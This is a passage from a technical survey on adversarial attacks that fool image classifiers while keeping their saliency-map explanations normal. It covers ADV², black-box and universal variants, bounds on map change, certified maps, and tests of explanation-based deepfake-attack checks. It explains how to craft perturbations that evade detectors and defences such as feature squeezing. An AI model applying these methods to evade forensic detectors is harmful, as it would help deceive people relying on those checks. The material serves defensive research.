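$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2+\tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

At $z = 0.1$ the function gives 0.995 instead of 1, and at $z = -0.1$ it gives 0.005 instead of 0. Closer to zero, its value varies with $z$, so the map has a usable derivative. In the tests on gradient maps, this function worked much better than the unsmoothed slope or a sigmoid curve.

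Ghorbani and colleagues use another common substitute called *softplus*:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A larger β brings the smooth activation function closer to a ReLU. With β = 100, the slope of the extra unit in the example falls gradually from 0.73 at $a = 0.61$ to 0.27 at $a = 0.59$, so the attacker can detect the boundary before crossing it. The attacker uses the smooth network only to guide the search, and the finished image has to work on the original network.

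### Adapting the attack to other maps

Class activation maps are easier to attack. The original version, CAM, is a sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps with fixed weights. Feature maps depend directly on the pixels, so ordinary gradient steps can steer the result, much as the mimicry attack steered tamper maps through the features behind them. Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients, so the ReLU problem returns for the weights, but the feature maps they multiply still give the attacker a gradient to follow, which is enough in practice to steer the map.

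Some systems train a separate network to produce the map in a single pass. Zhang's group tested one called RTS, in which an encoder extracts features from the picture and a second part turns them into a map. Attacks that targeted only the finished map often failed, so the group added a loss term that pulls the encoder's output towards the output it should have for the wrong label.

A method called MASK has no fixed formula or trained network for drawing the map. For each picture, it searches for a small region that lowers the label's probability sharply when noise replaces it. An attack on MASK is then one optimisation inside another:

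$$\min_x\; \ell\big(x, m^*(x)\big), \qquad m^*(x) = \arg\min_m\; \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x)$$

The outer problem is the attacker's, and the inner one is the search that MASK runs. ADV² alternates between them, because solving the inner problem again after every small change to the picture would take too long. It improves its estimate of the map by a few steps, then changes the picture while accounting for how that change would alter the map. The estimate drifts from the true map, so the attack replaces it with a real MASK map every 50 rounds.

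### What ADV² achieved

The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of everyday objects and two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. The wrong label was random, and no pixel could change by more than about 8 of 255 brightness steps. The distances in this table are for ResNet-50. Each is the average difference per pixel between the attacked image's map and the original map, on a scale from 0 to 1.

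| Type of map | Wrong label reached, ResNet / DenseNet | Distance after plain PGD | Distance after ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100% / 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The joint attack fooled the networks almost as often as PGD, which always succeeded. The networks gave the wrong label an average probability of at least 98%. A separate test on Grad-CAM had a 100% success rate and a distance of 0.07 instead of 0.22.

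The researchers also thresholded the maps and measured their intersection over union, which is 1 for identical regions. The average was above 0.5 for all four methods and above 0.9 for RTS. With a competition-winning skin lesion classifier, it was above 0.62 for all four. These averages suggest a person would notice little wrong, but a trained classifier might still detect the remaining differences, especially for MASK.

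The researchers then tested how freely they could choose the map by setting random targets. One kind was a rectangle or circle at a random place, with the value 1 inside and 0 outside. ADV² still reached the wrong label in at least 99% of cases. The CAM maps were 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the original, so the attacker had nearly complete control. For gradient maps, the distances were 0.10 and 0.16, a much weaker result. In another test, the target was the map of a photograph from an unrelated class, and ADV² reached the wrong label every time.

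Researchers also adapted ADV² to evade *feature squeezing*, a test that compares the network's output for a picture with its output for a simplified copy, such as a smoothed one, and flags the picture if the two differ. With a 3-by-3 smoothing filter, the test caught about 99% of the original ADV² images made for MASK and RTS. After the researchers added a term for the test to the loss, it caught 16.5% of the images made for MASK and 3.4% of those made for RTS. The overlap with the original maps hardly changed, going from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS. A different kind of smoothing still caught 52% of the adapted images made for MASK.

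This is the kind of joint optimisation that matters for combined forensic tests, because one image met three conditions at once and meeting the third did little to compromise the other two. A version of the attack that shifts pixels slightly sideways instead of changing their brightness also kept the maps similar, although MASK resisted it better than the other methods did.

### The gap between prediction and interpretation

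Zhang's group attributes these results to a "prediction-interpretation gap". Each map describes only one aspect of what the network does. A gradient map records how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, CAM uses the features of a late layer, and MASK tests how removing part of the picture changes the prediction. An attacker can keep that one aspect looking normal and change the verdict through the others.

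If this is right, an attack made for one kind of map should not automatically produce a normal map of another kind. The researchers tested this on ResNet-50. In the next table, each column is an attack, each row is the kind of map computed afterward, and each number is the distance from the original map.

| Map computed afterwards | Attack on plain gradient | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Attack on no map (PGD) |
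|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Most off-diagonal distances are about as large as those for PGD, which does not take the map into account. The attack on MASK produced a much larger RTS distance than PGD did. The attack on CAM transferred best, reducing the RTS distance from 0.22 to 0.13, still far above 0.01.

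A defender could therefore compute several kinds of map and compare them. Zhang's group suggests this but warns that an attacker who knows about the comparison could include all the maps in the loss. Different maps also disagree on images that haven't been tampered with, so the defender would have to decide how much disagreement is suspicious.

Their other defence, *adversarial interpretation distillation*, retrains the network that draws the map. Training alternates between the usual objective and a new one that rewards the network for giving an image and its ADV² version different maps:

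$$\ell_{\text{aid}} = -\lVert M(x) - M(x_{\text{attacked}})\rVert_1$$

When the researchers tried this on RTS, ADV² could no longer produce maps that resembled the originals, and maps of ordinary images stayed almost the same. In effect, the method trains the map to reveal attacks. It can't be applied directly to gradient maps or Grad-CAM because they have no trainable parameters of their own, so changing the map means changing the detector.

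### Fragile maps and curved surfaces

Gradient maps can change a lot while the verdict stays the same. In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the maps of 512 ImageNet photographs in three ways without changing any labels. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the network correctly recognised a lorry while the map highlighted a cloud above it. Of the three kinds of map in the main tests, integrated gradients were the hardest to disturb.

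Random noise that made each pixel 8 brightness steps lighter or darker also changed the map so much that fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This is a robustness problem in Böhme and Kirchner's sense. A check has to tolerate the map changes that ordinary processing causes, and an attacker can keep the changes from an attack within that tolerance.

A small change δ to the image changes the gradient map by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Ghorbani and colleagues used this to compare the direction that moves the map fastest with the direction that moves the score fastest. The two coincide in a single-unit model, but they were often nearly at right angles for 1,000 small images and a deeper network. This helps a joint attacker, who can change the score without moving the map in its most sensitive direction.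 In the earlier geometry of combined tests, two unrelated directions increase the required change by only 41%, though a map has thousands of entries rather than a single score.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, traced the fragility of saliency maps to curvature. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient of the score is perpendicular to that surface at every point. As an image moves along the surface, the gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat but can turn a lot over a short distance where the surface bends sharply. For example, moving a distance of 1 along a circle of radius 10 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees, while the same move along a circle of radius 0.5 turns it by about 115 degrees.

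They proved a bound for networks with softplus units, provided that the gradient does not get too close to zero. If $n(p)$ is the gradient map at image $p$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, $d$ is the distance between the images measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A ReLU is the limit of a softplus as β goes to infinity, so the bound becomes infinite for ReLU networks, whose surfaces have kinks where the map can jump.

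The attack in the same paper keeps the network's output $g$ fixed and moves its map $M$ to a target:

$$\min_x\; \lVert M(x) - M^*\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x) - g(x_0)\rVert^2$$

The manipulation worked on six explanation methods, each tested on 100 images, without changing the label the classifier gave any image. In one demonstration, the saliency map read "this explanation was manipulated".

As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a copy of the network with its ReLUs replaced by softplus units with β of about 1, while the original network still gives the verdict. This smoothing largely restored the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were much harder to manipulate even when the attacker targeted them directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of a picture, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes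 through the network.

Smoothing limits how far an attacker can steer the saliency map, but it also limits the accidental disturbance that a check could use to detect a careless attacker. The linear detector is the extreme case, since an attacker cannot manipulate its gradient map and the map contains no evidence of tampering.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) supports the link with curvature by deriving it again for a simplified one-layer model. In the same paper, training on attacked images produced sparser maps but could make them less stable relative to the network's output. Smoothing the feature maps during training restored much of that stability.

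### Steering a map without gradients

An attacker can also manage without the network's gradients. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use only the output scores and the map that the system returns for each query. Their attack adds random noise to the current picture $x$ to make $n$ trial versions $z_k$, computes a loss $L$ for each one, and estimates the gradient from the results:

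$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(z_k)\,(z_k - x)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise. Trial versions with a high loss pull the estimate towards themselves, and the attack then moves the other way. This also avoids the ReLU problem, because trial versions can land on the far side of a kink and reveal the change in the map.

The researchers allowed 50,000 queries per picture, although many runs stopped improving after about 25,000. They tested five kinds of map on 100 pairs of pictures for each combination of network and dataset. The attacked picture's map came to closely resemble the other picture's map, and the label never changed. The plain gradient was the easiest map to steer.

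The attack's loss function keeps the verdict fixed, but someone evading a deepfake detector wants to change it. The attack also needs the system to return a saliency map for every query, and a defender who uses maps only for an internal check has no reason to reveal them. The number of queries is also large compared with the average of 985 per frame that Hussain and colleagues needed to change only the verdict of a deepfake detector.

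Other attacks both change the verdict and steer the saliency map without access to the network's parameters. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe theirs, in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, as the first attempt to do so. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate images and keeps the best ones. *eXIAA* (2025) returned to the narrower aim of disrupting the explanation while keeping the prediction, and it also needs no access to the network's weights.

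### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every picture. A *universal* perturbation is a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, asked whether one pattern could change the labels of many pictures while leaving each picture's map intact.

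They trained a generator network to turn random noise into such a pattern, using the loss

$$\max\{\ell_{\text{verdict}},\, \delta\} + \lambda\,\lVert M(x + v) - M(x)\rVert_2$$

where $v$ is the pattern. Once the verdict loss falls below the threshold δ, lowering it further brings no reward, so training concentrates on the map. The researchers used the same ReLU smoothing as ADV².

On ImageNet pictures that the generator had not trained on, the patterns changed 76 to 85% of the labels, about as many as universal attacks that ignore the map. The maps benefited much less than with ADV². The next table gives the results for DenseNet-121, with overlap measured as intersection over union with the original map.

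| Type of map | Labels changed, ordinary / joint | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 77.0% / 76.6% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.0% / 77.5% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| RTS | 77.0% / 77.3% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The ordinary attack in this comparison also uses a generator. An older universal method had already reached an overlap of 0.68 on RTS, so the gain on RTS looks even smaller. A single pattern used on every picture can't be fitted to each picture's map. With a separate perturbation for each picture, the same approach changed every label on the same network and raised the Grad-CAM overlap to 0.66, compared with 0.57 under PGD.

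### Newer networks and other kinds of data

Researchers have since extended joint attacks beyond the networks and maps used in the original ADV² tests. *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (2022) introduced two variants, AdvEdge and AdvEdge+, and tested them on two networks with four kinds of map. *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) attacked vision transformers, a newer type of image network, together with the methods that explain them.

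Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, studied classifiers of signals such as heart recordings. They also offer a reason why ordinary attacks disturb an explanation. A signed step like the one in PGD changes nearly every input a little. Suppose there are $d$ inputs and the explanation should highlight only a small region Ω. Under certain technical conditions, the total importance that the map assigns outside Ω after one such step is on average at least

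$$c\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

for some constant $c > 0$. Each input outside the region may receive very little importance, but the total grows with the number of inputs. Their own attack, TSEF, therefore changes only a few connected stretches of the signal and adjusts the frequencies within them.

Three attacks, PGD, ADV² and TSEF, were tested on one synthetic dataset, and each explanation was scored on how well it matched the intended region, with 1 as a perfect match. With an explainer called TIMEX++, PGD produced the wrong label in 85% of cases but scored only 0.26 for the explanation. ADV² produced the wrong label in 80% of cases and scored 0.62, while TSEF did so in 85% and scored 0.85. With integrated gradients, the attacks were about equally good at changing the label, but the explanation scores were lower, at 0.19 for PGD, 0.42 for ADV² and 0.55 for TSEF.

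Wang and colleagues conclude that a stable explanation is a misleading sign of a robust decision. Their attacker had full access to the classifier and the explainer, and could change each value by up to 10% of the signal's range, about three times the limit in the ADV² experiments.

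## When a changed verdict must show in the explanation

Joint attacks succeed because a saliency map describes only part of what a network does. But complete maps, whose pixel scores add up to the detector's score, limit how much an attacker can hide. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that any attack that flips the verdict must change these maps by a minimum amount.

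### The two-class bound

A detector computes one score for "fake" and one for "real", so an analyst can draw a map for each. Call the maps $M_{\text{fake}}$ and $M_{\text{real}}$, the original fake face $x_0$ and the attacked version $x$. The attack lowers the "fake" score. By completeness, the drop equals the sum of the pixel-by-pixel differences between the old and new "fake" maps. A sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality), so

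$$Z_{\text{fake}}(x_0) - Z_{\text{fake}}(x) \le \lVert M_{\text{fake}}(x_0) - M_{\text{fake}}(x)\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. The same argument for the "real" score gives

$$Z_{\text{real}}(x) - Z_{\text{real}}(x_0) \le \lVert M_{\text{real}}(x) - M_{\text{real}}(x_0)\rVert_1$$

Adding the two lines and regrouping the left side gives

$$\big[Z_{\text{fake}}(x_0) - Z_{\text{real}}(x_0)\big] + \big[Z_{\text{real}}(x) - Z_{\text{fake}}(x)\big] \le \text{total change in both maps}$$

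The first bracket is the original margin between the two scores. The second cannot be negative, because the detector now labels the image real. Dropping it and dividing by two gives the bound. If $D$ is the average change of the two maps, then

$$D \ge \tfrac12\big[Z_{\text{fake}}(x_0) - Z_{\text{real}}(x_0)\big]$$

The bound still holds if the map's total leaves out the score of a fixed baseline, because that score cancels when we subtract one map from the other.

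Suppose the original face scores 6 for fake and −2 for real. The margin is 8, so $D$ must be at least 4. The attacker could bring both scores to about 2, which changes each map by at least 4. Or the attacker could leave the "fake" score at 6 and raise the "real" score to just over 6. The "real" map then has to change by at least 8, but the "fake" map need not change, so an analyst who looked only at the "fake" map might see no difference.

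The bound relies on adding absolute values. If a total change of 4 is spread evenly over a map of 14 by 14 cells, each cell changes by only 0.02 and the Euclidean distance between the maps is 0.29. An attacker can therefore reduce the Euclidean distance by spreading the change thinly, but not the sum of absolute values.

### How much of the change attackers could hide

ADV² kept the map for a single label similar, which the bound allows. Boopathy and colleagues tested whether attackers could do the same for two labels, using classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a simplified version of ImageNet. Their attack minimised the sum of a verdict loss and the change in the maps. For each image, they lowered the weight on the verdict loss as far as they could without the attack failing, to give as much priority as possible to keeping the maps similar.

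The table shows how much the class activation maps still changed, relative to the range of values in the original map. The last two columns show how much this figure changed when the perturbation budget grew by 60%.

| Images | Change, old label's map only | Change, average of both maps | Effect of larger budget, one map | Effect of larger budget, both maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.07 | 3.27 | 5% | 1% |
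| CIFAR-10 | 1.95 | 2.50 | 9% | 3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 49.3 | 62.0 | 6% | 2% |

On the two sets of photographs, measuring only one map understated the change by about a fifth, and a larger budget barely helped an attacker who had to control both maps. In one example, the attack made a network label a monkey as a fish. When the attack preserved only the "monkey" map, the "fish" map ended up less like its original than after plain PGD. Measuring one map instead of two mattered much less for integrated gradients. On CIFAR-10, the change was 4.95 for one map and 4.98 for two.

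The actual changes were also close to the theoretical minimum. The median change was 4.36 on CIFAR-10, where the median bound was 3.54, and 9.82 on MNIST, where the median bound was 8.11. This confirms that the bound is fairly tight, but it also means that little besides the bound limits the attacker.

### What a forensic analyst can do with the bound

To calculate $D$, the analyst needs the original fake, which only the forger has. An analyst who had both versions could find the perturbation by subtracting one from the other, and would not need saliency maps.

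She could try to approximate the original by smoothing the suspect picture, as feature squeezing does. If the detector classifies the smoothed copy as fake, the bound guarantees that the maps of the two versions differ, but it is easier to compare the verdicts, which also differ. If the detector classifies both versions as real, the bound doesn't guarantee any difference between the maps.

A more serious problem is that the proof never uses the similarity between $x$ and $x_0$. It holds for any image the detector labels real, including an unrelated, genuine photograph. In the example, the maps of every such photograph also differ from those of the original fake by at least 4. The bound separates the original fake's maps from those of every image the detector labels real, and the attacker wants the altered fake to join that second group.

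Suppose genuine photographs typically score −2 for fake and 6 for real. An attacker who gives the fake these scores must change the maps by at least 8 on average, twice the minimum, and the new maps have exactly the totals of a typical photograph. The analyst would need a minimum distance between the maps of attacked fakes and those of genuine photographs to catch this attacker. An ε-reliable attack closes this kind of gap, and the theorem does not rule out closing it.

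A less careful attacker might stop as soon as the verdict flips, leaving both scores near 2. Such scores would be unusual for a genuine photograph, but the analyst could see them without drawing a map. The map could add evidence only through how the total is distributed over the face, which the bound does not restrict.

The bound also applies only to some maps, including integrated gradients and the original class activation maps but not Grad-CAM or plain gradients. In the linear example, the gradient map stayed the same while the verdict changed. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) proves a bound in the opposite direction for a one-layer network smoothed with random noise. The gradient map at the nearest image that fools the network stays close to the original map, and more smoothing noise keeps it closer.

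Another problem is that software usually rescales a map before displaying it. If every entry of the "fake" map shrinks to a third of its value, its total falls from 6 to 2, but the displayed map looks the same.

Deepfake detectors have one advantage here because they have only two labels, so the defender can always draw both maps. With a thousand possible labels, a defender does not know which wrong label the attacker will choose, or therefore which second map to draw.

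### Training a detector to have stable maps

During training, the defender has the clean images and can attack them, so the missing original is not a problem. If $D$ stays below half the margin for every perturbation within the budget, none of them can flip the verdict. The theorem may therefore be more useful for building a detector that resists attacks than for catching attacks on an existing one.

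Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, had already trained networks this way with integrated gradients. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x_0) + \lambda \max_{x}\,\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x_0, x)\rVert_1\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, ℓ is the ordinary training loss, and $\mathrm{IG}(x_0, x)$ divides the change in loss between a clean image and a perturbed one among the pixels. If λ is 1 and a plain sum replaces the absolute values, completeness reduces the objective to the loss on the perturbed image, which is ordinary adversarial training. But contributions of +5 and −5 from two pixels cancel out in a plain sum, whereas their absolute values add up to 10, so training with absolute values penalizes both contributions.

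Chen and colleagues tested the networks with attacks that changed the maps but kept the verdicts the same. On photographs of flowers, only 8% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 after ordinary training, compared with 56% after adversarial training and 66% with a version of the new objective. That version reduced accuracy on clean images from 86.8% to 82.4%. The new objective was also difficult to optimise, possibly because it requires second derivatives. On MNIST, the penalty on the maps was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1.

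In 2020 Boopathy and colleagues replaced integrated gradients with class activation maps and penalised changes in the maps of all labels, giving more weight to labels with higher predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their two main versions classified 27% and 29% of attacked images correctly, compared with 17% for adversarial training. A version that penalised only changes in the true label's map classified 6.5% correctly, hardly better than ordinary training. On the simplified ImageNet, the method lowered accuracy on clean images by about 11 percentage points.

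*Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) showed that networks trained to give robust predictions could still be vulnerable to attacks on their maps, and proposed another penalty. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several approaches on a small subset of ImageNet. Their ResNet-50 results report sensitivity, the largest distance an attacker could find between the original and new gradient maps, both scaled to length 1. Sensitivity ranges from 0 to 2, and lower values mean more stable maps.

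| Training method | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Explicit penalty on the gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Smooth units in place of ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smooth units swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The explicit penalty made training about four times slower. The higher learning rate gave nearly the same result with no extra computation, because it steers training towards solutions with less curvature. The perfectly stable maps in the fifth row came from a network whose accuracy was no better than chance. Dombrowski's group avoids that loss of accuracy by taking the verdict from the original network.

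These gains often do not carry over to vision transformers if the map shows attention weights, which record how strongly the network connects different parts of the image. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the more concentrated they can become, the further an attacker can move them. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a higher learning rate allows more concentration, so raising it, which steadies gradient maps, can make attention maps less stable.

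Most of these tests of map stability keep the verdict fixed, so their sensitivity figures do not measure how often a check would catch someone evading a deepfake detector.

### Certified maps

Testing with known attacks cannot rule out a better attack, but a certificate can, for perturbations up to a limited size. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) introduced the first certificates for saliency maps, which guarantee a minimum overlap between the most important pixels before and after a perturbation. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) provides a bound for whole maps and notes that the bounds from an earlier general method were too loose to be meaningful for whole maps.

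Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They add random noise to 100 copies of the image, draw a map for each copy, and record whether each pixel is among the top $K$ percent. If a statistical test shows that a pixel would stay in the same group for more than a share τ of all noisy copies, the method certifies it. Otherwise it abstains. The certificate covers every image within a Euclidean distance of

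$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, $R$ is about 0.10.

With the certificate, an analyst could in principle know part of the original fake's smoothed map without having the original. The certificate covers every picture that differs from the suspect one by less than $R$, which includes the original if the attacker's changes were that small. The guarantee holds even if the verdict changed, because the theorem makes no assumption about how the map is computed.

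The certified radius $R$ is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. If they run from 0 to 1, changing each by 1/255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.5, or 15 times $R$. Hussain's group fooled a deepfake detector with changes of roughly 1/255 per pixel, so a certificate this small would be little use against such changes.

Many maps do not reach even this radius. The method could certify almost no pixels in input-level maps made with plain gradients, input times gradient or integrated gradients. RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, did best.

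A certified map can also be meaningless. Anani and colleagues could certify many pixels in maps computed from gradients at a network's last spatial layer, but only because the maps showed nearly the same grid pattern every time. These maps were no better than chance at picking out the right object in a collage of four pictures.

### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A detector combined with an explanation-based check is a classifier that answers real, fake or tampered. The check computes its map from the image and the detector, so the whole system is still a function of the image. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that covers all such systems.

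Call the system robust at distance ε for a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every image within ε of it, either gives the correct label or answers "tampered". Tramèr shows how to turn it into an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, with no "tampered" option:

1. Run the system on the suspect image. If the answer is "real" or "fake", keep it.
2. If the answer is "tampered", search all images within ε/2 of the suspect image for one that the system does not reject, and use its label. If there is none, guess.

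Suppose the attacker altered a fake face by at most ε/2. The search will find at least one image that the system accepts, because the original face is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the suspect image. Any other accepted image it finds is also within ε/2 of the suspect image and therefore, by the triangle inequality, within ε of the original, so its label must be correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

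The reverse also holds. If a classifier is robust at ε/2, a defender can achieve robustness at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. With unlimited computing time, adding a "tampered" answer therefore at most doubles the distance at which a defender can be robust.

Computing time is an important exception, because searching every image near the suspect one is not feasible for a neural network. The construction therefore does not produce a practical classifier, and detection could still be much easier in practice because it avoids the search. However, the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. He knows of no way to gain robustness by using more computation.

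He used the theorem to check the plausibility of 14 published methods for detecting attacks. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. If correct, this would imply a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The results for twelve of the 14 methods implied a breakthrough of this kind, which none of the papers mentioned. Most of the methods had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defence, and researchers later broke a number of them completely.

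One of the two exceptions, a method based on attribution maps, reported a result modest enough to be believable. Its reported robust accuracy on ImageNet was at least 30% with a budget of 2/255, while ordinary robust classifiers already achieved 55% at half that budget.

The same test works for deepfakes. If a check is claimed to handle 95% of faces correctly at a budget of 16/255, the claim implies that a slow detector could classify 95% correctly at 8/255 without any check. If such a detector would be surprising, the check probably needs to be tested against a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

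The theorem concerns whether a fooling image exists within the budget. Even if one does, an attacker with limited knowledge may be unable to find it. The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto part of the image.

### Batches, computing power and secrets

Later theory changes some of Tramèr's assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) shows that a classifier can have guarantees even against arbitrary test images if it classifies them in batches and may abstain on some. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a defence as a model plus a rule for flagging batches of inputs. The rule must not flag ordinary batches. If an attacker submits a batch, either the rule flags it or the model's error rate on it is at most seven times the rate allowed on ordinary inputs.

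Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found that detecting attacks and mitigating them are equivalent for classification tasks. Its October 2026 revision, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), takes account of both sides' computing power. If the attacker's resources are about the square of the defender's, every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders with those resources. The theorem does not determine which exists for deepfake detection.

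They also prove, under several cryptographic assumptions, that a defence that does extra computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed, published model. Tramèr's slow classifier also does its extra computation after seeing the input. But the proof is about generative tasks, and deepfake detection is a classification task.

A defender can also withhold information. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that checks a neural network's features for mismatches with a second set that depends on secret bits. It was 97 to 98% accurate in tests that combined all its features. Attackers who knew the design but not the bits guessed at the bits and made the two sets of features agree, which reduced the detector's accuracy to between 84% and 90% on three sets of small images.

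## Explanation-based checks tested against attackers who know them

Tramèr's theorem doesn't determine how hard it is to fool any particular check. The most direct evidence for deepfake detectors comes from a 2024 study by Pinhasov and colleagues. They built an explanation-based check, tested it on ordinary attacks, and then attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked.

### From face crop to second verdict

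Their system handles each video frame in four steps:

1. A face detector finds the face and crops the picture around it.
2. The deepfake detector classifies the crop. If it is fake, the system labels it fake and stops.
3. If the verdict is "real", the system computes a saliency map from the deepfake detector.
4. A pretrained ResNet-50 network turns the face and the map into feature vectors. Two further layers use these vectors to decide whether someone has attacked the image.

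The check therefore receives only images that the detector has classified as real. It can catch some fakes that the detector missed, and its false alarms are mostly genuine faces.

The videos came from FaceForensics++, a public collection with 1,000 genuine videos and 1,000 fakes for each of several manipulation methods. The researchers picked 60 videos at random, 50 for training and 10 for testing, which gave 20,000 training images and 5,000 test images for each combination of detector and map. Frames from one video look alike, so 5,000 images from ten videos are weaker evidence than 5,000 images of different people.

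They built checks for two deepfake detectors, the XceptionNet model from Hussain and colleagues' experiments and EfficientNetB4ST. They tried four kinds of map: the plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and *guided backpropagation*, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. The only attack in the training data was PGD with a budget of 16/255.

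### Attackers who ignore the check

The first tests used five attacks aimed only at the deepfake detector: PGD, FGSM, APGD, NES and Square. FGSM takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. NES and Square need only queries, and Square changes randomly placed square blocks of pixels. Without the check, the detectors recognised at most 6% of the attacked fakes, except that EfficientNetB4ST recognised 21% of those attacked with FGSM.

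The next table gives the check's average accuracy over the five attacks, counting attacked and unattacked images together. The last column shows how much longer the system took per image when it also computed the map.

| Map | EfficientNetB4ST | XceptionNet | Extra time, EfficientNetB4ST / XceptionNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 89.8% | 83.1% | 45% / 19% |
| Guided backpropagation | 90.3% | 75.8% | 46% / 52% |
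| Input times gradient | 89.1% | 76.8% | 36% / 21% |
| Integrated gradients | 86.2% | 78.4% | 3,316% / 1,539% |

Plain gradients had the highest overall average, which Pinhasov and colleagues give as 87.46%, although the ten individual results average 86.46%. Integrated gradients, the only one of the four maps with completeness, had the lowest overall average and took 3.6 to 8.4 seconds per image, compared with about a quarter of a second without a map. Each kind of map raised memory use from about 1.1 to 2.1 gigabytes.

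The averages include some weak results. With plain gradients on EfficientNetB4ST, accuracy was 99.6% against PGD but 62.3% against Square. If half the test images were unattacked, 62.3% accuracy means that the check caught only about a quarter of the Square attacks. The PGD result would then mean that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the unattacked images, so nearly all the errors in the Square test must be missed attacks.

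A small change in the attack could also make the check less accurate. With XceptionNet as the detector and input times gradient as the explanation method, the check's accuracy dropped from 86.6% for PGD to 54.8% for APGD, although the two attacks are closely related and neither was designed to evade the check. The check had probably learned peculiarities of the PGD images in its training data.

The researchers also trained a check on attacks against one detector and tested it on attacks against the other. Average accuracies ranged from 66% to 83%. Several of these figures are identical to the earlier results for XceptionNet, including all four for FGSM, so they may not be separate measurements.

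### What the blacked-out maps measure

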